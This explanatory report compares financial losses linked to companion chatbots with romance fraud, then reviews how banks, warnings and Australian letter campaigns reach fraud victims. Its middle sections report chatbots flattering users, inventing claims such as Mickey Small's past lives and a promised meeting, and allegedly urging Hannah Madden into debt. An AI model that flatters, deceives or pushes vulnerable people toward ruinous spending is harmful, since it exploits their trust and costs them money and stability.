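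Advertising is spreading to general assistants too. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced ads in the free version of ChatGPT. They worry that a chatbot could show ads when someone is particularly vulnerable, since users often reveal when they are lonely or upset. As of May 2026, they had no evidence that any company was doing this.

Product recommendations are harder to recognise as selling. ChatGPT already suggested products and directed people to particular websites before OpenAI announced the advertisements. According to Joshi and colleagues, users can rarely tell whether a suggestion comes from their own chat history, ordinary search results or a commercial arrangement. A person who has confided in a chatbot for months may take its suggestion as advice from a friend.

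A chatbot's product recommendation can mislead even when nobody has paid for it. Joshi and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on human feedback can lead models to recommend products more favourably than their internal assessments justify. Flattery has much the same cause, but a misleading recommendation may also lead the user to spend money.

Companies are also developing assistants that make purchases for the user, according to Joshi and colleagues. They wrote in May 2026 that chatbots did not yet control users' shopping carts. Companion apps are gaining some of the abilities such an assistant would need. In its April 2026 listing, Replika advertises internet access, unprompted suggestions and connections to the user's other apps, but does not mention purchases.

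An assistant with permission to buy could spend money without the user first seeing the price and deciding whether to pay. Joshi and colleagues give no example of an attached user losing money this way. If it did happen, the bank would probably see a payment to a genuine shop from a customer who had authorised the assistant to spend.

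## What losses have been documented, and how closely do they resemble romance fraud?

Few losses have been documented. The worst happened to people who quit work, spent their savings or ran up debts during months of long conversations with ChatGPT, not to people spending money in companion apps. Little of that money seems to have gone to OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. These cases resemble romance fraud in how much people came to rely on the conversations and how much they lost, but nobody was trying to collect the money.

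Nearly all the evidence comes from press interviews, lawsuits and support groups, so it overrepresents people for whom things went very badly. *'Social media on steroids'* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reports that hundreds of people who contacted the lawyer Meetali Jain blame chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who have lost touch with reality while using chatbots, has about 300 members, according to *'I applied to be pope'*, a report by the news agency AFP on eNCA. Neither number is a count of people who lost money, and neither can be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many people had similar experiences and told no one.

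### Paying for the companion itself

In the best-known case, a 28-year-old married woman known by the pseudonym Ayrin told The New York Times about her relationship with Leo, a boyfriend played by ChatGPT. She spent $200 a month on it, according to People's *Woman Confesses She Spends $200 a Month to Flirt with AI Boyfriend* (2025). That is about eight times the $24.98 cost of a month of Replika and one pack of gems. At that rate, her spending would pass $2,020, the typical loss in American reports of romance fraud, in the eleventh month.

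The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, includes the case of Ayrin, who reportedly became emotionally dependent on a chatbot and grieved when it lost track of their earlier conversations. Whether the $200 a month she spent was a loss depends on what she could afford and whether she was glad to have spent it.

Paul Hebert, a semi-retired technology worker in Nashville, paid the same amount for a different reason. In the Financial Times' *Artificial intimacy* (2026), he explains that he wanted ChatGPT to organise about 900 emails and other documents for a legal case. It later convinced him that OpenAI was watching him, and he became so frightened that he hid at home behind blackout curtains. He bought the subscription before any of this happened, so attachment can't explain the purchase, even though his payment would look the same as Ayrin's to a bank.

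OpenAI has also charged people for access to a model they were attached to. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes how OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, faced a backlash from attached users, and restored the model for those who paid. The number of people who subscribed just to get GPT-4o back would be some of the best evidence on how attachment affects spending, but only OpenAI could supply that number.

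There seems to be no equally well-documented case of someone who ruined themselves financially by buying gems, gifts or random draws in a companion app. Such cases may exist but go unreported, because small charges spread over many months make a poor news story and people who are ashamed of them may never mention them. Still, the worst documented cases do not involve the apps with the most elaborate ways of charging for affection.

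### How is spending spread across users?

No company or researcher appears to have published figures on how spending varies between users of companion chatbots, and averages don't show this. Suppose two apps each have 20,000 paying users and take in $1m a year. In one, everybody pays $50. In the other, 19,000 people pay $25 each and 1,000 pay $525 each. The average is $50 in both, but in the second app 5% of paying users provide more than half the revenue.

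The uneven pattern is probably more realistic, since free mobile games tend to depend on a small minority of heavy spenders and many companion apps charge in similar ways. Money Today's *Not a game?* (2026) describes Korean AI chat apps with paid currencies, rankings and chance-based events, which people use for more than two hours a day on average. According to Money Today's *AI Chat Apps Earning as Well as Games* (2026), Korea's games regulator believes such events could make the apps count as games and, in severe cases, lead to a gambling review.

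Even a full breakdown of spending wouldn't show who was harmed, because some people can afford a bill that would ruin others. Claypool cites Appfigures data in which 65% of adult companion app users are aged 18 to 24, an age when few people have much money. Claypool also cites a Harvard case study in which Replika's own research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as trauma, terminal illness, divorce or job loss. Those heavy users did not necessarily spend a lot, though.

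### Ventures that a chatbot encouraged

Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker and author, asked ChatGPT to play the main character of his latest thriller. The chatbot named itself Eva and wrote that it felt something like a spark of consciousness. He said it became "like a digital girlfriend", and he talked to it for up to five hours a night after his wife had gone to bed. He then gave up his freelance work and hired two developers to build an app that would make Eva available to everyone. He told AFP that he might have to sell the family home to cover his debts.

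AFP gives no total for Biesma's losses. Its reporters saw transcripts of his conversations, so the account doesn't rest on memory alone. None of the messages AFP quotes contains an instruction to quit his job or hire anyone. Biesma was also diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which he doubts because he had no history of mental illness. If the diagnosis is right, mania could explain the long nights of conversation and the reckless spending.

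Tom Millar, a former prison officer in Canada, asked ChatGPT about the speed of light in April 2025. He says it replied, "Nobody's ever thought of things this way." Within weeks, he had sent dozens of papers to scientific journals. He talked to the chatbot for up to 16 hours a day and spent his savings on things like a $10,000 telescope. He is now broke and separated from his wife. He had no romance with the chatbot, and praise for his ideas seems to have mattered more than affection.

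Both men's troubles got worse after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within weeks because it flattered users too much. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 that August, Millar found a way to switch back to the older model.

### Work given up and debts run up

Hannah Madden, 32, worked at a technology company before a mental health crisis that she blames on ChatGPT. *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations suing on her behalf, alleges that the chatbot pushed her to quit her job, encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards, and told her that "divine forces" would wipe out the debt. She was deeply in debt by the time she left psychiatric care.

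Madden's is the only case here in which anyone alleges that a chatbot urged a person to take on debt. If the allegation is true, hers is the clearest example of a chatbot causing a financial loss, but her lawyers' account gives no total. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026), a judge grouped several lawsuits against OpenAI so that one court could handle them together. The grouping does not settle whether any of the allegations are true.

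Smaller losses of income may be more common and less visible. Sarah, a 27-year-old who spoke to Out magazine under a pseudonym, missed work, sleep and meals after becoming attached to a girlfriend played by Google's Gemini.

### Losses to criminals posing through AI

TechRadar's *‘She lost a lot of money. She almost lost her house’* describes a woman who believed for a year that she was dating Jon Bon Jovi, because a criminal used AI to pose as him. The article promotes a documentary about scams, so the case is probably more dramatic than most. She would have learned something new from the usual warning that the man is not who he says he is.

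Criminals who use AI can also take large sums without any romance. Foran (2026) reports in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* that Judy Skene, an 86-year-old from Ontario, put more than $900,000 into a fake cryptocurrency platform. The fraudsters used a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of Canadian prime minister Mark Carney.

### A journey to meet someone who did not exist

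Edimar Rocha Martins, a 49-year-old building labourer from Imperatriz in north-eastern Brazil, followed a woman called Jéssica on social media. In her videos, she said she lived on a farm and wanted a man to share it with. *נסע 2,000 ק"מ לפגוש את אהבת חייו* (Ginzburg, 2026) reports that Martins had been lonely since his mother's death and came to believe Jéssica was interested in him.

In October 2026, he sold his belongings and spent about 36 hours on a bus to Belo Horizonte, more than 2,100 km away. He didn't know where Jéssica lived and couldn't reach her, so he showed her picture to people in the city and then asked a radio station for help. The staff told him she was AI-generated.

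Jéssica had more than 300,000 followers on TikTok, and the promises that persuaded Martins were addressed to all of them. They included "I want to support you" and "the farm will be yours", translated here from the Portuguese quoted in Imirante's *“Quero te bancar” e “a fazenda vai ser sua”* (2026). Martins apparently never sent money to whoever ran the account, who may have wanted only an audience. Imirante's *Caso de pedreiro enganado por mulher criada por IA é crime?* (2026) reports that police were looking into the risk of scams.

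The case was romance fraud only if somebody meant to take Martins's money. It wasn't harm from a companion chatbot, because he thought Jéssica was human and there is no sign that she ever answered him. But a false identity and his own hopes were enough for him to give up what he owned without anyone asking him for a payment.

Exposing the false identity stopped Martins from looking for Jéssica, but not from looking for a partner. He had health problems and at first couldn't get home, according to O Tempo's *Homem que viajou 2 mil km para encontrar 'namorada de IA'* (2026). Once he was back, he said he had no regrets and would find someone else, as Imirante's *Após buscar mulher criada por IA, pedreiro volta ao MA* (2026) reports. He resembles the romance fraud victims who went from one fake partner to the next because the next one might be real.

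### Who received the money?

| Person | Known cost | Who received the money | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayrin | $200 a month | OpenAI | Press interview |
| Biesma | Freelance income, two developers' pay, debts | Partly the developers | Press interview and transcripts |
| Millar | His savings, including a $10,000 telescope | Presumably shops and other sellers | Press interview |
| Madden | Her job, an overdraft, credit card debt | Not given | Her lawyers' summary |
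| Sarah | Missed work | Nobody | Pseudonymous interview |
| Martins | His belongings, the cost of the trip | Partly a bus company | Press and radio interviews |
| Woman deceived by a fake Bon Jovi | "A lot of money", almost her house | Criminals | Press feature |
| Skene | More than $900,000 | Criminals | Press interview |

In the worst chatbot cases, much of the money went to people who had done nothing wrong. The developers were paid for their work, and whoever sold Millar the telescope had no reason to refuse his order. Taking the money back from them would be unfair, unlike taking it back from a fraudster. Some of the harm was lost income, which involved no payment that a bank could have blocked.

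### Does the argument for the comparison hold?

The argument for borrowing protections from romance fraud has four steps:

1. In romance fraud, attachment drives losses as well as false identity.
2. Companion chatbots create attachment of the same kind.
3. That attachment leads some users to spend money in ways they would otherwise reject.
4. Protections for romance fraud victims are therefore relevant to companion users.

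Whitty's interviews are good evidence that attachment contributes to romance fraud losses. But the victims who paid again after learning the truth had usually been told a new lie, and Skene lost a fortune to a lie that didn't involve romance. A more cautious conclusion is that attachment makes lies easier to believe and harder to stop believing. If so, attachment to a chatbot that didn't lie might cause much less financial harm.

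In the worst cases, though, the chatbots made false claims. Mickey Small, a 53-year-old aspiring screenwriter in California, knew she was talking to ChatGPT. In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), she recalls that the chatbot told her she was 42,000 years old, which she thought was "absolutely insane", but the claim began to feel real after enough repetition.

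According to the Financial Times, ChatGPT then told Small about a Hollywood producer who, it said, had been her partner in 87 past lives. It produced a spreadsheet of what they would earn together and promised that the producer would walk into a particular Los Angeles bookshop at 3.14 pm on 24 May 2025. Small waited there holding a card, but nobody came. Similarly, Pam, the romance fraud victim, waited at an airport for a man who did not exist.

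ChatGPT first suggested that the woman might still be real, but apologised for misleading Small when she demanded an explanation. A fraudster would more likely have blamed an accident and asked for money. Small was left heartbroken rather than in debt, but someone who believed that spreadsheet might well have borrowed against it.

The claim that companion chatbots create attachment has the most support. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots made people sadder to lose access, though the average effects were modest. Noé Campo, who reads his users' conversations on Seewa AI, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that some of them share their daily lives and "get attached". People who date online, the group that romance fraudsters typically target, also seem willing to try such relationships. Tait cites a report by the software company Norton in which 67% of online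 daters were open to dating a chatbot, though this does not show that they would become attached to one.

The attachment is less clearly of the same kind. Romance fraud victims usually pay to bring a meeting closer, whereas a woman who loves a customised version of Claude isn't waiting to meet it in person. Without a meeting to postpone, a companion chatbot lacks the fraudster's best reason for asking for another payment. Small's case closely resembled romance fraud because ChatGPT invented a meeting. Biesma's planned app may have had a similar effect by giving him something to work and pay for.

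The third step, from attachment to unwanted spending, has the weakest evidence. Ayrin may have been happy with her bill. Hebert bought the same subscription for office work, and Millar was responding to flattery about physics. In Biesma's and Madden's cases, a mental health crisis could have caused the spending even without the chatbot, or the chatbot could have caused or worsened the crisis. Later interviews can't establish which explanation is right, and someone suing a company has a reason to blame its product.

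A company could test this step more directly by asking users, outside the app and a week after a purchase, whether they would buy the same thing again. If attached users regretted their purchases much more often than other users who had spent the same amount, that would be evidence that attachment was affecting their judgement. But lonely or unhappy people might be more likely both to become attached and to regret what they buy, which could also explain the difference.

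A bank can ask why someone is suddenly emptying their savings without knowing whether a criminal, a chatbot or an illness is behind the payment. Protections that respond to sudden, unaffordable spending are therefore relevant to people like Biesma and Madden even if the third step is wrong. But a bank has little reason to intervene in a steady $200 subscription that the customer can afford, however attached the customer is to the chatbot.

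### Comparing the features

The table compares romance fraud with two easily confused kinds of loss: losses from paying for a companion chatbot and losses from acting on what a chatbot encourages.

| Feature | Romance fraud | Paying for a companion | Acting on a chatbot's encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Yes | Usually not | No, but often other false claims |
| Intent | To take the victim's money | To sell a product | No sign of intent to take money |
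| Escalating requests | Common | Upgrades and extras at set prices | Growing commitments, but few direct requests |
| Secrecy | Fraudsters often demand it | Little evidence of it | Isolation in some cases |
| Loss beyond means | Common in serious cases | Plausible but poorly documented | Yes, in the worst cases |
| Value received | Conversation, but no real partner | The companionship the user paid for | Excitement and praise, but little that lasts |

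Intent matters for prevention as well as blame, because the same safeguard could be harder to defeat when no criminal is involved. If a bank blocks a payment, a fraudster will look for another way to get the victim's money. A chatbot gains nothing if a user buys a telescope, so it has no comparable reason to work around the block, though it may still agree with a user who wants to.

The two kinds of chatbot loss also escalate differently. In a companion app, the company sets the prices and offers the upgrades. Biesma's commitments grew along with his beliefs, from images and songs he hoped would promote his book to an app with two developers. The documented cases of either kind don't show a chatbot inventing one emergency after another and asking for a larger sum each time, as romance fraudsters do.

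The resemblance to romance fraud is easiest to overstate when it comes to secrecy. Fraudsters ask victims to keep the relationship secret because a friend might expose them. But Ayrin's husband knew about Leo, and Biesma wanted to talk about Eva in public. He felt betrayed when his wife asked him not to mention the chatbot at a social event, and came to feel that only Eva was loyal. He became isolated without keeping Eva secret, and a chatbot can contribute to this kind of isolation just by siding with the user against everyone who doubts them.

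Madden's lawyers make the more extreme allegation that ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and advised her to turn away the police. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, told The Logic that chatbots isolate people by persuading them of their own genius or righteousness, and compared chatbots to cults. His view is based almost entirely on one relative's experience, but it fits Biesma's case.

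### Do users know what they are paying for?

Most people who pay for a companion chatbot know that it is software, pay a published price and get something they value. On this view, comparing them with fraud victims is condescending. Many people spend $200 a month on hobbies their friends don't understand, and nobody suggests that a bank should intervene. An essay in Maclean's describes how an electrician, lonely and estranged from his wife in a remote Alberta town, came to feel that a chatbot had saved his life. If he is right, its value to him far exceeded the price of any subscription.

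The objection is convincing for most users. One test of a payment is whether the person would still have made it knowing all the relevant facts. Someone who paid for a soldier's visa would not have done so knowing that the soldier didn't exist. Many romance fraud victims also found their conversations comforting, but that doesn't change the result of the test. An ordinary companion subscriber already knows the most important fact, that the partner is a chatbot, and pays anyway.

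But a user can know that a chatbot is software and still believe false things it says. Small never mistook ChatGPT for a person, yet she still believed in the producer. A label reminding her that she was talking to an AI probably wouldn't have helped. This point applies to people who act on a chatbot's false claims, not to someone who buys a companion a new outfit because they like it.

Even when people understand what they are buying, that understanding may not weaken their attachment. A user quoted in *AI girlfriends and boyfriends are making their mark amid artificial intelligence boom* (Hadero, 2024) says "I know she's a program", but adds that the feelings still "get you". In *My story as an AI addict*, an anonymous post on a sobriety forum, a former Character.AI user feels guilty about continuing even though they knew the stories were designed to suit their wishes.

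This is weak evidence of financial harm. The post is about shame, not money, and people who write on a sobriety forum are unlikely to be typical users. People also regret many purchases they made freely and with full information. Regret is a better sign of a problem when someone has repeatedly tried to stop paying and failed, as happens with gambling.

Published prices can still leave users unsure how much they are spending. A monthly price doesn't show the total after three years, and in-app currencies can make even a single purchase hard to price. Better information would fix much of this, and the reasons for providing it hold whether or not the spending resembles fraud. The fact that a user values the companion also doesn't show that they can afford it, since people can go into debt for something they love.

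A user's understanding can also change over time. Biesma made an informed choice when he asked ChatGPT to play a character from his own novel, since he knew he had invented her. Months later, when he made the costly decision to hire the developers, he held beliefs about her that he has since called a lie.

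## What happens when a bank warns or questions a customer who trusts the fraudster?

Many customers who trust a fraudster pay despite the bank's warning, and some give the bank a false reason for the payment. Helping customers check the fraudster's story has worked in individual cases, and Australian authorities found that most people stopped sending money after they were told by letter that they might be victims. But nobody appears to have run a controlled test of bank warnings, questioning or letters on romance fraud, so it is unclear how much money any of them saves.

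### Sixty frauds that banks did not prevent

The most detailed evidence on how banks handle these customers comes from the FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (October 2025). The regulator reviewed six firms, including retail banks and payment firms, and examined 60 confirmed cases, with losses ranging from £100 to £428,249.

In 42% of the cases (about 25), victims gave the bank misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence. Some claimed to have met the fraudster in person or described a long relationship. One produced fabricated documents to justify a payment. In 25% of cases, fraudsters coerced victims into taking out loans, borrowing from friends and family or selling what they owned. One of these victims entered an individual voluntary arrangement, a formal agreement to repay debts that is an alternative to bankruptcy. In 15% of cases, the customer had already been defrauded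 while banking with the same firm.

All 60 victims lost money because the FCA left out frauds that banks had prevented, so the percentages don't measure how often questioning works. Suppose banks question 1,000 customers who are about to pay a romance fraudster. If 900 stop and 42 of the 100 who pay misled the bank, the bank was misled in 42% of completed frauds. If only 100 stop and 378 of the 900 who pay misled the bank, the figure is still 42%.

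Losses in these cases may also be higher than the banks recorded, because some investigators counted only ordinary bank transfers and left out cash withdrawals, card payments and gift cards.

### What a bank can notice

Banks caught some of the frauds partway through, and missed others that look obvious in hindsight.

| What the bank could see | What the bank did |
|---|---|
| A customer's first cryptocurrency payments | Investigated them, which can reveal that a fraudster is directing the customer |
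| Five fairly small payments to one new payee in a day | Held the last two for review and prevented further loss |
| A login from a new device | Suspected that someone had taken over the account, then discovered a romance fraud |
| Six payments abroad totalling over £131,000, from a customer with no history of them | Missed them |
| 403 payments in a year, totalling over £72,000 | Missed the pattern |
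| 15 international payments made through a branch, totalling £190,000 | Accepted that the customer was buying property, without asking for documents |

Some firms also looked for combinations of signs, such as spending on dating sites followed by a loan that the customer promptly sent to a money transfer service. Online dating and loans are common, so neither means much alone, but few customers do all of these things in quick succession unless they are being defrauded. Banks also checked whether the customer had been a victim before and whether the payee had a history of fraud concerns.

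The first payments in a fraud are the hardest to spot. The FCA found that fraudsters often began with low-value requests, which look like a customer's ordinary spending. Once a bank treats a payee as trusted, it is less likely to flag later payments. Suppose a bank checks any payment of more than £1,000 to a new payee. A fraudster asks for £40, then £75, then £150. By the time he asks for £2,000, he is no longer a new payee, so the bank doesn't check the payment.

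The 403 missed payments averaged only about £180 each, much like the small, frequent requests that Whitty described. Adding up everything a customer sends to one payee would be more likely to catch such payments than checking each one separately, although it would also flag rent and childcare.

In some cases, fraudsters also told victims to open an account at a particular firm, move money into it and send it on from there. The victim's main bank then sees a transfer to the customer's own account, while the new bank has no past spending to compare the onward payment with. The FCA suggests that services for sharing data on known victims, such as Cifas APP Victim Check, could help address this problem.

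### Scripts and conversations

The FCA found missed opportunities and poor outcomes in nearly all the cases it reviewed at one firm that relied heavily on standard scripts in its customer chats. This is weaker evidence against scripts than it seems, because every case in the review ended in a loss, whatever method the bank used. But there is good reason to expect scripts to fail, because fraudsters often know how banks' controls work and can tell victims what the bank will ask and how to answer. A customer who has rehearsed an answer to "Have you met this person?" may struggle to explain why the money is going to an account in somebody else's name.

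Better questions don't help if staff ignore the answers. One victim openly told the bank that the payments were cryptocurrency for a partner in the military in Iraq, who supposedly could not accept money any other way. The bank also had screenshots of the conversations. Although this is one of the most common stories in romance fraud, staff approved the payment without challenging it and failed to recognise the fraud in four interventions.

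In the cases the FCA considered good practice, staff helped customers reach their own conclusions. One employee shared online resources and case studies about romance fraud and encouraged the victim to look for similarities. In a follow-up call, the victim confirmed their suspicions, and the bank prevented further losses. Other staff helped victims check the fraudster's claims, for example by using a reverse image search to find where else a photograph appeared online.

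A reverse image search also convinced Janet, a 70-year-old from Perth, Australia, who believed she was in a relationship with an engineer called Richard McCarthy. According to WA ScamNet's *Western Australians lose $10.9 million to heartless romance scammers* (2015), published by the state's consumer protection agency, she grew suspicious when they could never meet. She once went to the airport and found he wasn't there. A friend then searched for his photographs and found they belonged to an actor and musician from New South Wales.

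Victims often do this kind of checking themselves. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026), a study of victims in a non-Western country, describes how they tried to find out whether a partner was genuine, while stigma made it hard to discuss their doubts openly. The study recommends "whisper networks", in which people privately share warnings. A bank employee who helps with an image search may offer similar help to someone too ashamed to talk to family.

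Some banks also kept trying after the first conversation. One made 11 calls over six weeks to support a single victim, and another invited customers to branch meetings and showed them educational videos. Banks did this even for low-value payments, since acting early can prevent larger ones. The cases show that these methods can work, but how often they do is unclear because the FCA did not compare them with shorter conversations.

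### What it costs a victim to believe the bank

A romance fraud victim who believes a warning has to face the "double hit" of losing the money and the partner at once, and perhaps admit that a friend who doubted the relationship was right. Ignoring the warning costs the victim only the next payment, and may cost nothing if the partner is real.

Even a suspicious person might pay if they value the relationship enough. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability *p* that their partner is a fraudster. The partner asks for an amount *A*, and the person expects that refusing would end a genuine relationship worth *V* to them. Their expected loss is *p* × *A* if they pay and (1 − *p*) × *V* if they refuse, so paying seems better whenever *V* is greater than *pA* / (1 − *p*).

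If a customer is asked for £500 and thinks there is a 20% chance of fraud, paying seems worthwhile if the relationship is worth more than £125 to them. Even at 80%, the relationship only has to be worth more than £2,000. People don't put a price on their partners like this, but the calculation shows that a warning can make someone much more suspicious without changing what they do. It also shows why fraudsters threaten to leave, since the threat makes victims think refusing is more likely to end the relationship.

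Checking a photograph is easier for victims because they don't have to refuse or accuse anyone. Similarly, a user who would ignore advice to give up a companion chatbot might still accept a question about what they can afford.

Fraudsters also teach victims to distrust warnings. Carter found that some bring up fraud themselves, so the victim thinks of them as opposed to it before any warning appears. *Mental States* reports interviews with young victims in China, about nine of 17 of whom had seen an on-screen warning while paying. Six skipped it, four explained it away, and two asked the scammer about it, with some doing more than one of these. Several thought it was a general notice meant for other people, or a fault in the payment system.

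### Experiments on warnings

The wording of a warning can affect whether people pay, but giving them a way to back out seems to matter more. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested both in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, using an imitation banking app. The 8,958 British adults who completed the study decided whether to make each of three payments: a bill for a new kitchen, a second-hand laptop and overdue tax. One of the requests was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had a financial incentive to make the genuine payments and refuse the fraudulent one.

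The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the app. One resembled current banking apps, and others added warnings about how much the customer could lose, prominent buttons to cancel or postpone the payment, or both. Some versions showed warnings mainly when a payment looked risky.

With the ordinary app, 22% of people made the fraudulent payment. The extra warnings cut that to about 18%. Combining the buttons with warnings aimed at risky payments cut it to 4%, but also reduced the share of genuine payments people completed from 57% to 50%. People refused many genuine payments even with the ordinary app, probably because the instructions had told them that some requests might be fraudulent.

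When the fraudulent request came third, the extra warnings no longer made a detectable difference, while the version with buttons and targeted warnings cut fraudulent payments from 18% to 1%. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain imaging experiment that suggests one reason. People's response to a security warning had weakened by the second time they saw it, and it kept weakening with each repetition. People who learn to ignore warnings in one system may also ignore similar ones elsewhere. A bank that warns customers about every payment could therefore make its most important warning less effective.

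Akesson and colleagues did not test romance fraud, and the buttons might help its victims much less. Someone buying a laptop from a stranger may be glad of a chance to cancel, but a romance fraud victim wants the payment to go through. They could at least postpone it without refusing their partner.

*Mental States* reports a two-month test on real payments at Alipay, a Chinese payment service. When Alipay's software suspected fraud, about four million users saw the standard warning, which told them to "Beware of Fraud" and listed common types of scam. Randomly chosen groups saw new warnings instead. One group of 43,015 read that their transaction was highly likely to be fraudulent, that the other person might be using a fake identity and that the money would be difficult to recover. Another group of 153,470 read that they might be the target of a scam, along with specific tricks to look out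 for and advice to verify the order on an official platform.

| Warning | Frauds per 10,000 warnings | Safe payments completed per 10,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 9,458 |
| This transaction is probably fraudulent | 13 | 9,036 |
| You may be the target of these tricks | 17 | 9,086 |

The paper gives fraud rates of 0.24, 0.13 and 0.17 without a unit, but the rates must be percentages for its significance tests to make sense. Based on these rates, the new warnings reduced fraud by about 46% and 29%. The paper reports improvements of 62.3% and 45.8%, which do not match.

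The standard warning already named several scams, so naming them is not enough. Both new warnings told users that the payment they were making might be a fraud, which addresses the belief that warnings are for other people. But they also differed from the standard warning in length, layout and advice, so we can't tell from the test which change mattered. The test also didn't examine romance fraud separately. The most effective warning reduced safe payments too, with about 38 fewer going through for every fraud it prevented.

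Adding detail to a warning does not necessarily make it more effective. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a large workplace study of emails designed to trick people into dangerous actions, found that short and detailed warnings both helped, with no significant difference between them.

We can learn less from banks' own figures than from these experiments. Over two months, customers of the Australian bank NAB abandoned A$48.5m of payments after receiving a scam warning, according to the bank's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025). Some of that money would have gone to fraudsters, but some belonged to customers who were scared off genuine payments or who paid another way. In a survey reported in Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only a third of British adults said they read the warnings before paying.

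### Warnings inside dating apps

By the time a bank sees a payment, the victim may have spent months falling in love. A dating app could warn them much earlier, when they would have less to lose by believing the warning. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, from the website of Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), similarly suggests that online marketplaces could warn customers before they reach the payment screen.

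Most public campaigns also come early, but they have to cover so many kinds of fraud that people may not recognise their own situation. CREST, a British security research centre, calls this "white noise". People can also forget the advice long before they need it. GASA's *Uganda IVR Fraud Policy Brief* reports that campaigns of tips and warnings make people more cautious in general but don't reliably improve their judgement in the moment, and that the effects fade within months.

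A warning inside the conversation could refer to what the other person has just written. In *Research reveals online romance scammers' tactics, and how to defend against them*, Wang (2023) proposes that dating apps scan messages for words such as "money", "MoneyGram" and "bank", then alert the user. CREST describes a system, then still in development, that uses AI to warn people as they chat.

These systems may have little time to work, because fraudsters move victims to private messaging early and usually ask for money later. An app that looks for the word "MoneyGram" may never detect it. Updated guidelines for Australian dating sites recommend showing warnings to people who are about to leave the site, according to *Targeting scams*, from the country's consumer regulator, the ACCC. The request to move is a sign that an app can detect, although many genuine couples also exchange phone numbers.

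The closest randomised trial, *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, concerned sexual grooming rather than fraud. It tested messages to high-risk users of an online communication platform. Among women, the messages reduced risky behaviour, such as using the platform at night, and the violations that followed. Some of these effects lasted 12 weeks. The messages had no effect on men, and the protection did not last in direct messages. If warnings about romance fraud had the same weakness, they would fail in direct messages, where most of the grooming takes place.

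Warnings can also target the fraudster. Wang and colleagues sent active scammers messages urging them to stop. One message mentioned a friend who had been arrested for the same offence and faced five years in prison. Scammers who received these messages replied less often. Such warnings might drive a fraudster away from one conversation, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone lost less money.

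Research on preventing romance fraud is scarce. *Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review, found 44 studies of the crime, and most described how it works or profiled the people involved.

### Letters to people who were already paying

The largest attempt to warn probable romance fraud victims took place in Australia, where authorities could see international money transfers. Project Sunbird began in Western Australia in March 2013. Police looked for people sending money to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. According to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*, they excluded genuine transfers, such as business payments and money that African residents sent to relatives.

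The consumer protection agency then wrote to everyone left on the list. The first letter, addressed to "the householder", said that someone there might be the target of a fraud and invited them to get in touch. People who kept sending money received a second letter, addressed to them by name. Officials followed up some cases with phone calls and meetings. SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* reports that detectives planned to visit 20 people in one town who had sent a total of A$76,684 to Africa.

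The ACCC started a similar project in other parts of the country in August 2014. The table includes its results and Sunbird's, taken from The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim* and WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review*.

| Project and period | Stopped after the first letter | Stopped after the second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbird, March 2013 to July 2014 | 66% | 44% |
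| Sunbird, 2014–15, within three months | 78% | 62% |
| Sunbird, 2014–15, after further monitoring | 72% | 50% |
| ACCC, August 2014 to the end of 2015 | 75% within six weeks | not given |

In Sunbird's early results, a further 14% sent less money after the first letter, as did 33% after the second. Many recipients were probably romance fraud victims, since 80% of those who contacted the ACCC reported a dating or romance scam, although they may differ from those who didn't make contact.

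These numbers are encouraging, but they don't show how many people stopped because of the letter. Some would have stopped anyway because they had run out of money or discovered the fraud. If 40 of every 100 recipients would have stopped within three months without a letter, the letters account for only 26 of the 66 who did. The projects had no comparison group, such as randomly chosen people whose letters were delayed. The ACCC sent differently worded letters, but The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* says the results did not show clearly which wording worked.

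Some victims may also have sent money elsewhere. The projects covered only transfers to the countries they monitored, and a fraudster who learns about a letter can supply an account in another country. Janet's "engineer" had her pay into a Malaysian account, which Sunbird would not have detected. In 2015, the ACCC detected A$8.7m going to the countries it monitored, but estimated that the victims it identified that year had lost almost A$35m in all, including earlier payments and money sent to other countries.

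The second letter was less successful than the first, probably because it went to the people most committed to the relationship. The ACCC also reports that people are more likely to stop if a warning reaches them before they have invested heavily in the fraud. This fits the calculation above, since a newer relationship is easier to give up.

A letter may also have practical advantages over a warning on a payment screen. The recipient can read it at home, with no payment waiting and perhaps no fraudster on the phone, and it refers to transfers they have actually made. But nobody has compared the two directly, and letters arrive only after money has gone. In *Using financial intelligence to target online fraud victimisation*, Cross (2016) examined Sunbird, the ACCC's project and a similar one in South Australia, and supported the approach for its potential to reduce repeat victimisation and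 the harm from fraud.

All three projects had closed by 2019 because of limited resources, and a government research institute called for their return, according to The Mandarin's *Work needed to prevent online fraud, AIC says* (2019). Australia has since tried a cheaper method, sending warnings by text message, which the National Anti-Scam Centre's *More than 5000 Australian victims receive text warning over romance scam* describes.

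### After the fraud comes to light

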